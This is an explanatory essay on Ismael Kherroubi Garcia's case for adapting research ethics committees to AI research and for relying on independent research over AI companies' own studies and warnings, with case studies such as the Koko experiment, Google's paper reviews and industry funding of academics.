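# Ismael Kherroubi Garcia's case for research ethics governance in AI labs and academia

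## Kherroubi Garcia's work and how research ethics committees operate

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia is a consultant and writer on research governance, meaning the policies, staff, training and committees an institution uses to oversee its research. He applies it to artificial intelligence in universities and companies. Much of his work concerns research ethics committees, which review research proposals before work starts and can demand changes or refuse approval. Americans call them institutional review boards.

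### Career

He came to the subject from management. According to Kherroubi Garcia's CV, he finished a degree in business management at the University of Alicante in 2015, worked in financial sales at Bloomberg, and then moved into human resources at the Art Fund and the Royal Opera House. He later took a master's degree in the philosophy of the social sciences at the London School of Economics, with a dissertation on building research teams from different disciplines. While studying for it he also ran the research ethics committee of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as its Research Ethics Governance Manager from April 2020 to January 2022. (In a second CV, Kherroubi Garcia gives the title as Ethics Research Assistant and the end date as December 2021, though the duties largely overlap.)

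In August 2022, Kherroubi Garcia founded Kairoi, a consultancy in AI ethics and research governance. His advisory work includes communications strategies, technical standards, public engagement and governance practices, according to *Building a responsible culture of AI Innovation* (2023), Torchbox's interview with him for nonprofits. He also founded and co-leads the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network (RAIN), which runs a column series with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit.

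The Montreal AI Ethics Institute publishes a recurring survey of the field, the State of AI Ethics Report. In the foreword to *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025), Renjie Butalid, a co-founder of the institute, names Kherroubi Garcia and Connor Wright as co-editors. The volume came out of a partnership with Kairoi, according to the institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors* (2026). Butalid and Wright are the only editors of *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026). Kherroubi Garcia is not among its listed contributors, but they thank him in the acknowledgments along with other supporters and advisers.

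### How a committee reviews a project

A committee's work begins when a researcher sends it an application, usually while planning a study or seeking a grant. Kherroubi Garcia describes this process most fully in *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report he wrote with four co-authors for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI. The applicant explains what the study involves, what could go wrong for participants, and how the team will protect their data and get their informed consent, which is their agreement to take part after learning what the research involves.

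Many committees then use a checklist to identify applications that need review by the full committee. These include projects that involve children or another vulnerable group, and projects in which researchers deceive people, for instance by setting up a fake account to study right-wing communities online. Otherwise, one or two members may handle the application, sometimes looking only at a few matters such as data storage.

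The reviewers treat the applicant's account of the risks as a kind of testimony. They judge whether it is believable, add risks the applicant missed, and ask for more information. A committee might ask how a participant can withdraw halfway through, or whether someone could identify participants by matching the "anonymous" data with another dataset. The answers often lead to conditions, such as a clearer consent form or stricter limits on who can see the data. The committee then approves the project, withholds approval until the researchers change the design, or rejects it. Researchers have good reason to comply, since many journals and conferences will not accept a study that needed approval and did not get it.

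After approval, the committee normally does not check the project again. This matters for AI because a team training a model often cannot know what the model will reveal, or what other people will do with it, until the work is well under way.

Most members of research ethics committees are volunteers. American rules require at least five members from varied professions, including one from outside the institution. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council recommends at least seven, and the Health Research Authority, which oversees committees for health research, recommends 18. Some universities use one central committee for all reviews, while others divide the work among several. The University of Exeter, for example, has a central committee and 11 more in its colleges and disciplines.

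Research ethics committees focus on how a study will treat its participants. They mostly leave the honesty and reliability of the findings to peer reviewers, who see the work once it is finished. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees generally did not assess how research would affect anyone else.

### Medical origins and the limits of "human subjects"

The narrow remit comes from medicine. In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners set out ten principles for acceptable medical experiments in their verdict. These principles, now called the Nuremberg Code, made a subject's voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and a 1975 revision gave independent committees the job of judging risks to research subjects.

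In the United States, ethics review grew out of domestic scandals. For 40 years the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute studied untreated syphilis in Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. The researchers deceived the men about the study and withheld the cure when one became available in the 1940s. A 1974 law required review board approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department, and in 1991 the government extended the requirement to federally funded human-subjects research in general. The Belmont Report of 1979 supplied the principles that American boards still use: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Britain's first committees started informally in the National Health Service around 1966, and most British university committees date from after 2000.

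These rules all assume that the researcher and the subject deal with each other directly. The doctor knows who the patient is, and the patient can ask questions, refuse, or leave. Most committees review only this kind of work, called "human-subjects research", which means research on people or their identifiable data.

A project that trains a model on public data can easily fall outside ethics review. Suppose a university team wants to build software that guesses a personal trait from a photograph of someone's face. The team downloads Flickr Faces HQ, a collection of 70,000 face images that other researchers took from a photo-sharing site and released for reuse. On the committee's checklist, the team can truthfully answer that it will meet no participants, deceive no one and collect no new data. Many guidelines don't require ethics review for the use of public or existing datasets, so the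 project may never reach a committee, or may get only a light check.

Yet many people have a stake in it. The people in the photographs may not have known that their pictures would train such a system. Workers on sites such as Amazon's MTurk may have labelled the images for very low pay, and some committee members are unsure whether those workers count as human subjects. Someone may later use the software on people who were never in the dataset. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites two similar real studies, one that tried to infer sexual orientation from faces and another on recognising members of China's Uighur minority. Both used images from the internet, and the institute says both passed ethics review because they did not count as human-subjects research.

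Another gap in American rules, more important for companies, is that they exempt privately funded research. A company that pays for its own research generally has no duty under these rules to submit it to a board, so having a corporate ethics committee, meaning a research ethics committee or similar body inside a company, is largely its own choice.

Some AI research does fit the old model. Kherroubi Garcia (2023), in his own summary of *Looking before we leap*, starts with a nonprofit that had its mental health supporters use ChatGPT to write replies to people seeking help. The founder said the experiment was exempt from informed consent. The experiment's subjects were identifiable and vulnerable, and a committee would have known what to ask. The face-recognition project is harder to review, because a committee could follow its usual procedure correctly and still miss most of the people affected.

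### The 2022 report

*Looking before we leap* is an attempt to work out what committees would need to handle the harder kind of case. Kherroubi Garcia co-authored it with Mylene Petermann and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Niccolo Tempini of the University of Exeter and Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute. The findings belong to all five, and the report doesn't attribute any recommendation to him in particular. According to his CV, he helped design the workshops behind the report, led some of the group discussions and wrote a mock research project for participants to examine.

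The evidence came from a review of existing studies, workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and eight interviews with experts. This is a reasonable way to find out what committee members and researchers struggle with, but not how often committees miss a harmful project or whether the proposed changes would help them catch more. The Ada Lovelace Institute also acknowledges that it covered only Britain, Europe and the United States, and that it could not easily verify what companies said about their procedures.

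The paper describes six challenges for research ethics committees. Committees lack time, money and training, and few have members who understand both the technical methods and the field where a project will apply them. The principles they use come from medicine and fit badly when researchers never meet the people whose data they use. Newer AI ethics principles mostly concern products and give committees little help with research. Projects that involve several institutions, or a university and a company, may face several committees with different standards. A 2011 survey of American boards found that some approved projects outright while others heavily restricted or rejected similar ones. Review happens too early to catch later problems, such as bias in a finished model. Companies also keep their reviews largely secret.

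As of 2022, the corporate committees in the workshops tended to consider wider social effects as well as effects on participants, and they had more staff than university committees. One described reviewing projects repeatedly, even after publication. But none of those interviewed had outside experts or members of the public on its board, and no corporate AI lab was found to have published its criteria for ethics review.

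Three of the eight recommendations are for the committees. The first is that researchers should write a societal impact statement, an account of how a project could affect people beyond its participants. Stanford University had already tried something similar by making funding from its AI institute conditional on a review of social risks. In a pilot with 41 submissions, 58% of those who submitted said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but they come from researchers whose funding depended on the review, and they don't measure whether it prevented harm.

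The workshop participants disagreed about whether a committee should be able to refuse a project because of a worrying statement. Some thought it should. Others did not want institutions deciding which research is acceptable on the basis of harms that had not happened, and preferred to require researchers to write the statement without anyone judging its content. The Ada Lovelace Institute leaves the question open. If a committee cannot act on a statement, a careless team can write a few paragraphs and carry on, but a committee with that power will have to make contested political judgments that earlier medical committees mostly avoided.

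The second recommendation is to repeat ethics review at several stages of high-risk projects, for example at data collection and again before publication. Researchers and committee members could agree on milestones that trigger another review, such as a new partner joining. The authors also suggest returning to some projects two or three years after publication to see what became of the work. In the face-recognition example, a second review would let the committee see what the model can do before the team releases it. The authors expect that such a system could take several times the hours that committee members now give, which is hard to ask of volunteers.

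Third, committees should bring in people from a wider range of disciplines and people the research is likely to affect. These members would need to be paid and to have enough standing for the other members to listen to them.

Two recommendations are for institutions that do research. The first is that universities and companies should set up training hubs where researchers and committee members can find past cases, guidance and lists of datasets to avoid. The second is that corporate labs should publish their review criteria, report how many projects they approve, amend and reject, and consult outsiders. Some participants objected that openness would give away trade secrets. The authors thought companies could discuss the general issues without disclosing confidential details, provided they also reported what they did as a result.

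The remaining three recommendations are for governments, funders, conferences and journals. An international effort should produce a "Belmont 2.0", a set of shared principles for AI and data science research, with more say for regions that had little part in writing the earlier codes. Funders and publishers should reward researchers who think about social effects. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required impact statements in 2020, but some researchers called them a box-ticking exercise, and the next year the organisers moved the subject into a general checklist. The British government should also set aside money for ethics review. Most of the other recommendations depend on this one, since multi-stage review and broader membership both cost far more than the present system.

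Kherroubi Garcia's position rests on two claims. The first is that AI research should be governed by adapting existing ethics committees and research governance departments. As Kherroubi Garcia put it in 2023, there is "no need to reinvent the wheel". The second, which recurs in Kherroubi Garcia's columns for RAIN and the Montreal institute, is that independent research is a better guide to AI than the statements of the companies selling it.

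## The case for adapting existing ethics committees to AI

Kherroubi Garcia made this argument most directly in May 2023, at the end of his summary of the 2022 report. He thinks AI researchers should use ethics committees and the governance departments around them, which have existed for decades, before inventing something else. The field already has many sets of moral principles, and in his view people should stop debating which values belong in them and start "operationalizing" them by turning them into routines that researchers follow. Committees can help with this if institutions adapt them and pay for the work.

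### What the argument depends on

Much of the appeal of adapting an existing committee is practical. A new body for reviewing AI research would need notice of projects before they start, reviewers with no stake in them, staff to keep records and follow up on unanswered questions, and enough authority to stop a senior colleague's work. A university with an ethics committee already has these things. Its researchers also expect to apply for approval, and a new body could take years to win the same cooperation.

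The argument depends on people in the field knowing their values well enough to act on them, which is only partly true. Nearly everyone who writes AI principles favours fairness, but a reviewer can't use that principle alone to decide whether a useful medical model justifies a small risk to people who never agreed to have their data used to train it. Still, medical committees have made such judgments for decades without a complete theory, and AI research may never be reviewed if the field waits for agreement.

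The case depends mostly on the claim that existing committees can change enough to handle AI. If they mainly lack money, training and a wider remit, adapting them is probably cheaper than starting over. But if nobody can tell from a proposal what a model will do or who will use it, a better-funded committee may review proposals more carefully and still make the same mistakes. Kherroubi Garcia accepts that committees need "adapting and adequate resourcing", but he offers no evidence in the commentary that adapted committees do better.

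A Welsh example suggests that the change is at least possible. The SAIL Databank holds over 30 billion records, mostly from Wales, about people the researchers will never meet. Proposals to use the core data go to a review panel that includes public health bodies, the British Medical Association and members of the public. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the panel considers whether a project would improve health or public services, and whether its results could identify individuals or small groups. Approved researchers work inside a secure system, and SAIL staff check any results before releasing them.

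SAIL shows that a panel with public members can review research on existing data, and that the research can be reviewed again before publication. But SAIL has an advantage over most committees because researchers cannot get the data without its approval. A team that downloads photographs from the internet can get its data without anyone's approval.

### A history with more than scandals in it

Kherroubi Garcia's work on the history of research ethics also shows what he thinks committees are for. In November 2021, while at the Turing Institute, he released the first version of an online timeline, *A History of Research Ethics* (2021). He later renamed it "An Incomplete History of Research Ethics", and explained the project in an August 2022 post for Open Life Science, a training programme for open research projects.

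Kherroubi Garcia has three objections to how the history of research ethics is usually told. Accounts tend to begin after the Second World War, as if nobody had thought about the ethics of research before then. They draw their lessons from disasters and abuses, such as the Tuskegee study or Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. And they rely on Western philosophy, usually Aristotle, Kant and Bentham, which is how he was introduced to the subject as a postgraduate in London.

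The timeline, *A History of Research (Ethics)*, starts much earlier, with the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law that punished physicians who harmed their patients. Other entries include al-Ruhawi's *Practical Ethics of the Physician*, from around 900, and the ethics of the Nahua people of Mesoamerica before the Spanish conquest. Kherroubi Garcia uses the Accademia dei Lincei, a scientific academy founded in Rome in 1603, to raise questions about researchers and their funders, and Princess Dashkova, who became director of the Petersburg Academy in 1782, to raise questions about women in research institutions. The timeline still includes the scandals, with two entries on Tuskegee and four on the atomic bomb, but "research tragedies" is only one of its four categories. The others cover laws and codes, improvements to research, and wider access to knowledge.

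If a committee's only purpose is to prevent another Tuskegee, it succeeds by stopping bad projects, and a researcher with a decent project will mostly want to get past it quickly. Kherroubi Garcia thinks this approach "misses the potential for ethics to promote good". In a useful example from the timeline, William Russell and Rex Burch's 1959 book on animal experiments, they asked scientists to replace animals where they could, use fewer of them, and refine their methods to reduce suffering. A committee with that attitude would talk to researchers early and suggest changes that improve the study.

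The history is a good reason to want committees like this, but it doesn't show that they can work this way. The two roles also conflict somewhat, since a reviewer who has spent months helping to design a study may find it hard to reject.

Kherroubi Garcia tried to put the supportive approach into practice through The Turing Way, an open handbook on data science that volunteers write. In *The Turing Way Guide to Ethical Research*, a project report, Kherroubi Garcia, Carter and Batchelor describe how they started the handbook's ethics guide. They wanted a first draft and ten contributors, and finished the programme with several draft chapters and some outlines. Eight people worked on the guide at a writing event in November.

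The Turing Way handbook now has a chapter on committees, *Research Ethics Committees Processes*, which names no individual author. According to the chapter, committees support researchers who lack the time or experience to think through the ethical questions in their work, though the researchers remain responsible for what they do. The chapter also mentions a less generous purpose, protecting the institution's reputation.

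### The Turing Institute's committee

Kherroubi Garcia was a recruitment officer at the Turing Institute before he took over its research ethics committee, then called the Ethics Advisory Group. He was the only person in the role and reported to the group's chair. By his own account, he did the first review of every application and brought research teams together to discuss their work. He also trained senior and early-career researchers.

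Kherroubi Garcia told Torchbox that he had "overhauled" the committee. According to his second CV, he designed the new review process with the institute's General Counsel, its chief lawyer. He also wrote a new questionnaire for applicants, drawing on The Turing Way and David Leslie's 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety.

The projects he worked on included an observatory for online harms, research on trustworthy identity systems, and the COVID app from NHSX, the health service's technology unit. Most of these could affect many people who never took part in a study, so they are a fair test of whether a committee can consider more than the effects on participants. He doesn't describe what review changed in any of them, or say how many applications the group amended or refused.

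A practice application from Turing Data Stories gives a better idea of how the group could adapt. The volunteer project publishes short analyses of open data, such as one on who the first COVID lockdown protected. In its *Turing Ethics Advisory Group practice application form*, the team describes its goals and methods, then answers questions about consent, privacy and security, and other harms to individuals, society or the environment.

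Different people would write the stories, using data that nobody had chosen yet, so the group could not review them all in advance. After discussions with the group, the team asked it to review the project's checking process instead. Authors would assess each idea at the start, and other contributors would check the finished story before publication. They would confirm, for example, that the data had an open licence and that combining datasets was unlikely to reveal anyone's identity. This is a sensible way to handle many small projects, but it leaves the individual decisions to people inside the project.

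### The institute's later policy

By 2022 the Turing Institute was planning to review projects repeatedly. The Ada Lovelace Institute described a model based on "DevOps", in which software teams continuously test and correct their work. Researchers would talk to the committee while defining a project, then return for further review when they accessed open data, analysed it or prepared to publish. A team that wants to release synthetic data, for example, cannot know all the ethical problems in advance. The model would require permanent specialist staff, a pool of practising researchers as reviewers, and people with the power to reject a project even after it had won funding.

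The Alan Turing Institute's board had already approved a new ethics policy on 29 November 2021, shortly before Kherroubi Garcia left. The institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy*, last updated in December 2024, doesn't name him. The General Counsel's office owns the policy, so some of his design may survive, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The policy covers much more than human-subjects research. By default, it applies to any original research that the institute's researchers carry out or that the institute supports with more than minimal staff time or computing. It also applies to other research connected with the institute if a reasonable person would probably have ethical concerns about it. A Turing team training a face-recognition model on public photographs would therefore have to apply for ethics review.

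Researchers first complete a short self-assessment, then a full application. Staff send back applications that don't meet the basic criteria and sort the rest by how serious the concerns are. At least one reviewer examines each remaining application before it goes to a panel of three to nine people. The chief executive decides the hardest cases and can refer them to the institute's Audit and Risk Committee. Researchers must follow any reasonable conditions attached to an approval, but recommendations are optional.

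The policy provides for one main review, preferably before the research begins. Staff may later check whether a team has met its conditions, and the panel can then change its opinion. The panel may also examine a sample of projects that researchers considered exempt, and outside auditors may examine a sample of past decisions. These checks go further than a single approval but fall short of the repeated reviews in the 2022 plan.

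The panel is also not very independent. Its chair and vice-chair must be employees, and most of its members should be too, where practical. A lay member is optional. The chief executive has the authority to reject a funded project but also has reasons to keep funders happy.

Even when researchers have a lawful basis for using personal data without consent, asking for consent may still be the more ethical choice, according to the policy. This point also helps with cases outside the institute.

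### The Koko experiment

Kherroubi Garcia's main example in 2023 was the mental health experiment, where the law and research ethics seemed to require different things. Koko, the nonprofit that ran it, lets people who need help exchange short anonymous messages with volunteers. In October 2022, it let volunteers use an AI model to draft their replies, and they could edit, send or reject each draft. Kherroubi Garcia calls the model ChatGPT, but it was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. About 4,000 people received help this way, in around 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

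Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. People had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times had halved, to less than a minute. But he said the messages stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write them. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them.

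Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding and that "people" referred to him and his team, who found the messages sterile and ended the test after a few days. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each AI-assisted message included a note that it was written with "Koko Bot".

Morris also argued that Koko had not needed formal consent. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Morris said the experiment "would be exempt" because he did not plan to publish the results. Morris also pointed out that users had signed Koko's standard agreement, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023). These are weak ethical reasons, because a bad reply can harm a person whether or not anyone publishes the data, and people learn little about a particular experiment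 from a general user agreement. His legal position was much stronger. Edwards first reported that such research was illegal without consent or a board's waiver, then corrected this because the rule covers only federal research.

The Turing Way's chapter suggests that committees ask about a project's purpose, data and methods, consent, privacy and security, and effects on society. For Koko, a committee would probably have asked questions like these:

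- What does Koko want to find out? A high rating for a message doesn't show that the person who received it felt better the next day.
- Could staff judge sample replies before anyone in distress sees one?
- How will Koko make sure that volunteers read a draft properly before sending it?
- Has the person asking for help agreed to this, as well as the volunteer? Can they choose to hear only from humans?
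- What extra protection will teenagers have, since Koko serves them too?
- Who will see the messages, including at OpenAI, and how long will they keep them?
- How will Koko exclude people in crisis, and what would make it stop the test?

Morris later answered part of the last question. In *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), he says Koko always directs higher-risk users to crisis lines and that it monitored the responses closely. A committee would have wanted this in writing before the test. It would also have seen what Koko planned to tell its users, which might have prevented most of the later argument about who knew what.

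None of these questions requires a new theory of AI ethics, so the Koko case supports Kherroubi Garcia's claim that existing committees have useful skills. A committee might well have approved a version of the test. John Torous, a psychiatrist who criticised Koko, told Gizmodo that services like it could have real benefits. He also complained that companies in this field often leave failed experiments unpublished, so others cannot learn from them.

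But Koko didn't have to ask a committee, and a better university committee would not have changed that. After Koko was criticized, Morris said it was looking at ways to have an outside board review changes to its product, but that review would also have been voluntary. The same gap had appeared in 2014, when Facebook revealed that it had altered the news feeds of 689,000 people to study whether emotions spread between them. Kherroubi Garcia's approach would cover such companies only if a law, a funder or some other outside body made them submit to review.

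### Affected people and workplace culture

Kherroubi Garcia doesn't expect committees to do this work alone. In July 2023 he told Torchbox that organisations need a culture in which people understand what AI tools can and cannot do. He divides those involved into innovators, who develop AI; buyers, who choose it for an organisation; and end users, who include nearly everyone. He advises organisations to start by working out which of their staff a tool affects and what each could contribute. If a charity wants a fundraising chatbot, for instance, its fundraisers can judge the tone and its designers can make it easy to use.

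Kherroubi Garcia also wants organisations to involve the public, partly so that people trust the tools and partly because users notice problems and uses that developers miss. Trying to win trust can turn into publicity, which he warns against, and he says that the materials given to participants must be accurate.

He mentions other difficulties. Organisers have to decide how much power to give participants, from almost none to control over the decision. Participants may know little about AI and need an introduction before they can criticise a particular tool. The group can also easily end up being mostly white, university-educated men from Western countries. Including one optional lay member on the Turing panel is a small step towards public participation.

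His consultancy, Kairoi, has tried to bring the same ideas into hiring. Its *Responsible AI Interview Questions* are meant to help employers find out whether job candidates understand the limits of AI. There are versions for innovators such as engineers and product managers, for buyers in departments such as finance and human resources, and for end users. Employers can also adapt them for executives and board members.

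Kairoi says it kept the questions vague to suit many workplaces, and that adapting them may take specialist knowledge. This is a significant limitation, because Kairoi designed them partly for organisations just starting to think about AI. Those organisations are the least likely to have a specialist who can adapt the questions or judge the answers.

His more recent writing on participation is more radical. In *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) criticises centralised, top-down AI governance for making the technology's future seem inevitable. He lists four responses proposed by Tania Duarte and colleagues at We and AI, a volunteer community. People can resist harmful AI together, refuse to use it in particular settings, reclaim it by building tools for their own communities, or reimagine what technology should be for. He is most interested in reimagining, because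 it begins with the future people want. The column announced a June 2026 workshop at a conference in Montreal, where participants would tell stories from their own lives about the technologies that matter to them.

Kherroubi Garcia doesn't mention ethics committees in the column, and they fit awkwardly with it. A committee is a small group that an institution appoints, and it usually reviews a project after researchers have chosen what to study. Public workshops could help decide what is worth building, and committees could examine how researchers do the work, but he doesn't explain in the column how he would connect the two.

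## The case against relying on AI companies' own research and warnings

Kherroubi Garcia made the second half of his case in his 2026 *Tech Futures* columns. He distrusts AI companies as a source because they also influence much of what scientists and the public hear about the technology.

### The fossil fuel comparison

In his March 2026 *Tech Futures* column, Kherroubi Garcia compares AI companies with the oil industry. In the 1940s, oil firms set up the Smoke and Fumes Committee within their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. Its members included Shell and Esso, now ExxonMobil. He thinks it is reasonable for a company to study its own product, but he objects that these firms learned how carbon emissions affect the environment and kept the information from climate scientists and governments.

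His main example from AI is Google, which began a "sensitive topics" review of its scientists' work in 2020. Employees described the review to Reuters for *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they studied subjects such as face analysis, race, political affiliation, the oil industry, China, or bias in Google's own services.

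In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. One draft paper warned that recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, could promote disinformation and political polarization. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they removed every reference to Google products. The published version says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

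Kherroubi Garcia quotes the manager's instruction but leaves out what came next: "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". The full message is milder than his quotation suggests, but the warnings still disappeared from the paper.

In another case, Google's researchers found that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers cut a passage on the laws this might break, and Google published the rest. This differs considerably from what the oil companies did, because Google let its scientists reveal the problem, even though it influenced how they described it.

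### Timnit Gebru's departure

The dispute over Timnit Gebru is closer to the oil example, because Google tried to stop a paper. Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team. In 2020, she and five co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the risks of large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. They discussed the models' energy use, training data too large for anyone to check for bias, and convincing text that could mislead people. Google's search engine used one of these models.

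Kherroubi Garcia says Google fired Gebru for defending the paper. Gebru also says the company fired her, after she questioned an order not to publish it. But according to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, Gebru said she would leave unless the company met certain demands, and it accepted "her decision to resign" (quoted by VentureBeat). Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", as MIT Technology Review reported in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given internal reviewers only a day.

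Gebru said she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her vacation, but Google cut off her email before she got back, so part of the dispute is whether her message was a resignation. Google's explanation of the review is hard to accept in full, because the draft had 128 references and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Dean later apologized for how he had handled her exit, according to Bloomberg.

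Reuters could not determine whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" review. Kherroubi Garcia puts the two events in one sentence, as if one led to the other, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

### Company review and ethics review

Google's process looks a bit like ethics review, because researchers consult other people before starting risky work and those people can ask for changes. The motives overlap too, since university committees also protect their institutions. A Public Seminar (2024) article on Google's ethics board describes avoiding legal liability as one of the main functions of such bodies.

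An ethics committee reviewing the recommendation paper might have asked whose viewing histories the researchers used and whether anyone could identify those people, but it would normally have left the conclusions to peer reviewers. Google's manager, by contrast, intervened in the conclusions shortly before publication, and the changes protected Google's products. A committee that can demand safeguards for other people but cannot edit findings has much less opportunity to protect its employer's image.

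Outsiders also need to know which kind of review a company is doing, which is a good reason for companies to publish their criteria, as the 2022 report recommends. Limits on what reviewers can change also matter at public institutes, since a panel like the Turing Institute's is meant to consist mainly of employees.

### The Partnership on AI

Kherroubi Garcia's other example of companies influencing research is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 to study AI's effects and develop good practice. He writes that some of its university and nonprofit members came to believe their role was to make the effort look legitimate, and that the companies did not listen to them.

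The evidence for this comes from a few people. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described a dispute there in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). In 2018, the Partnership was drafting a statement on software that helps courts decide whether to jail people before trial. The draft treated the software's bias as a technical problem that better data could solve, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using the software at all. One colleague wrote in an email that the nonprofits' membership "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". The group urged the lab's director to withdraw the lab from the Partnership, but it stayed.

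The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the Partnership was unlikely to support one. Terah Lyons, its director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She said some companies had made small changes, but she would not name those involved in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. By then, more than half of the Partnership's 100-plus members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups.

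These accounts show that some members felt used, but they don't show how many did. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published his criticism even though it lists the Partnership on AI among its partners.

### Industry money in universities

Kherroubi Garcia also says that AI companies fund university researchers and so influence their questions and even how they present their findings. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) documented such funding among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Counting graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, the number rose to 32.

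The sample is small, and all four universities are elite institutions with unusually good access to industry money. The researchers also could not find funding information for another 16 ethics professors. Among all AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had direct company money, the same share as among the ethics professors. If companies were trying to buy favourable work on ethics in particular, one might expect the share to be higher among the ethics professors.

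Industry's presence in the field has grown. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, where the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020.

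Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that this pushes research towards ever larger, general-purpose models, which suit companies with huge amounts of data and computing power. That is plausible, and a company can influence a field this way without altering any results. In one example from The Intercept, Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of research on algorithmic fairness, said she had long cared about discriminatory advertising. Managers at Microsoft, her employer, encouraged the work because a new advertising system "free of regulatory problems" would be good for business. Microsoft influenced which question got attention, but this doesn't make her answer wrong.

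The claim that funding changes how researchers present their findings has less support. Court cases exposed documents showing that tobacco industry funders refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla have no similar documents for AI and say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. They think repeated contact and the need for grants can bias people even without that intent. Testing this would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question, which neither paper does.

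Google has denied that it works with universities to influence policy, though a former member of its policy team described using a professor for that purpose. Some academics reacted defensively to early versions of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper, and some readers suggested that peer review could deal with conflicts of interest. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that people in medicine also had peer review and did not consider it enough. But they accept that researchers often cannot study commercial systems without the companies' cooperation.

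Kherroubi Garcia's own example shows how hard it is to separate independent research from company research. He praises FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, for work that challenges the industry, but Google sponsored it in each of its first three years. FAccT also published "Stochastic Parrots", and four of the draft's six authors worked at Google. Company money doesn't prevent critical research, although Gebru's experience may discourage people from doing it inside a company.

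### Warnings as a sales tactic

In his February 2026 *Tech Futures* column, Kherroubi Garcia writes that "Science has become a problem for Big Tech CEOs". He argues that rigorous research threatens the stories that keep technology share prices high, so executives try to control what people know about AI. They compare their products to Nobel Prize winners and PhDs, and their companies produce training courses. Technology companies made 60% of the free material on the British government's AI Skills Hub.

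Kherroubi Garcia's main example is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said on a podcast that "God AI" might exist one day, but so far in the future that it shouldn't dominate discussion now. He also asked why "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" were telling governments about the end of the world. Kherroubi Garcia concludes from the mention of PhDs that Huang sees science as a threat. This is a lot to infer from one remark, especially as Huang complained about CEOs too.

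In his June 2026 *Tech Futures* column, Kherroubi Garcia criticises executives who warn that AI is dangerous. He calls this FUD, or "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer who had started a rival computer company, coined the term in the 1970s. He said IBM's salespeople planted these feelings in customers considering his machines, so that they would stay with IBM even if his product was better.

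Kherroubi Garcia changes the meaning so that a company spreads fear about its own product and gains trust by doing so. If a technology is dangerous and very hard to understand, people may decide that only its developer can be trusted to make it safe, or even to design the rules for it. One of his examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 because it was worried about malicious uses. The other is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release generally because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

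IBM's tactic helped it by scaring customers away from a competitor, but a company that calls its own product dangerous may scare away its own customers and attract regulators. The introduction to the column says such warnings help "keep regulators at bay", but Mythos seems to have had the opposite effect. By early May, the White House was considering rules on the release of new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Kherroubi Garcia could reply that large companies want rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. But the theory is very hard to test if both more regulation and less regulation count as evidence for it.

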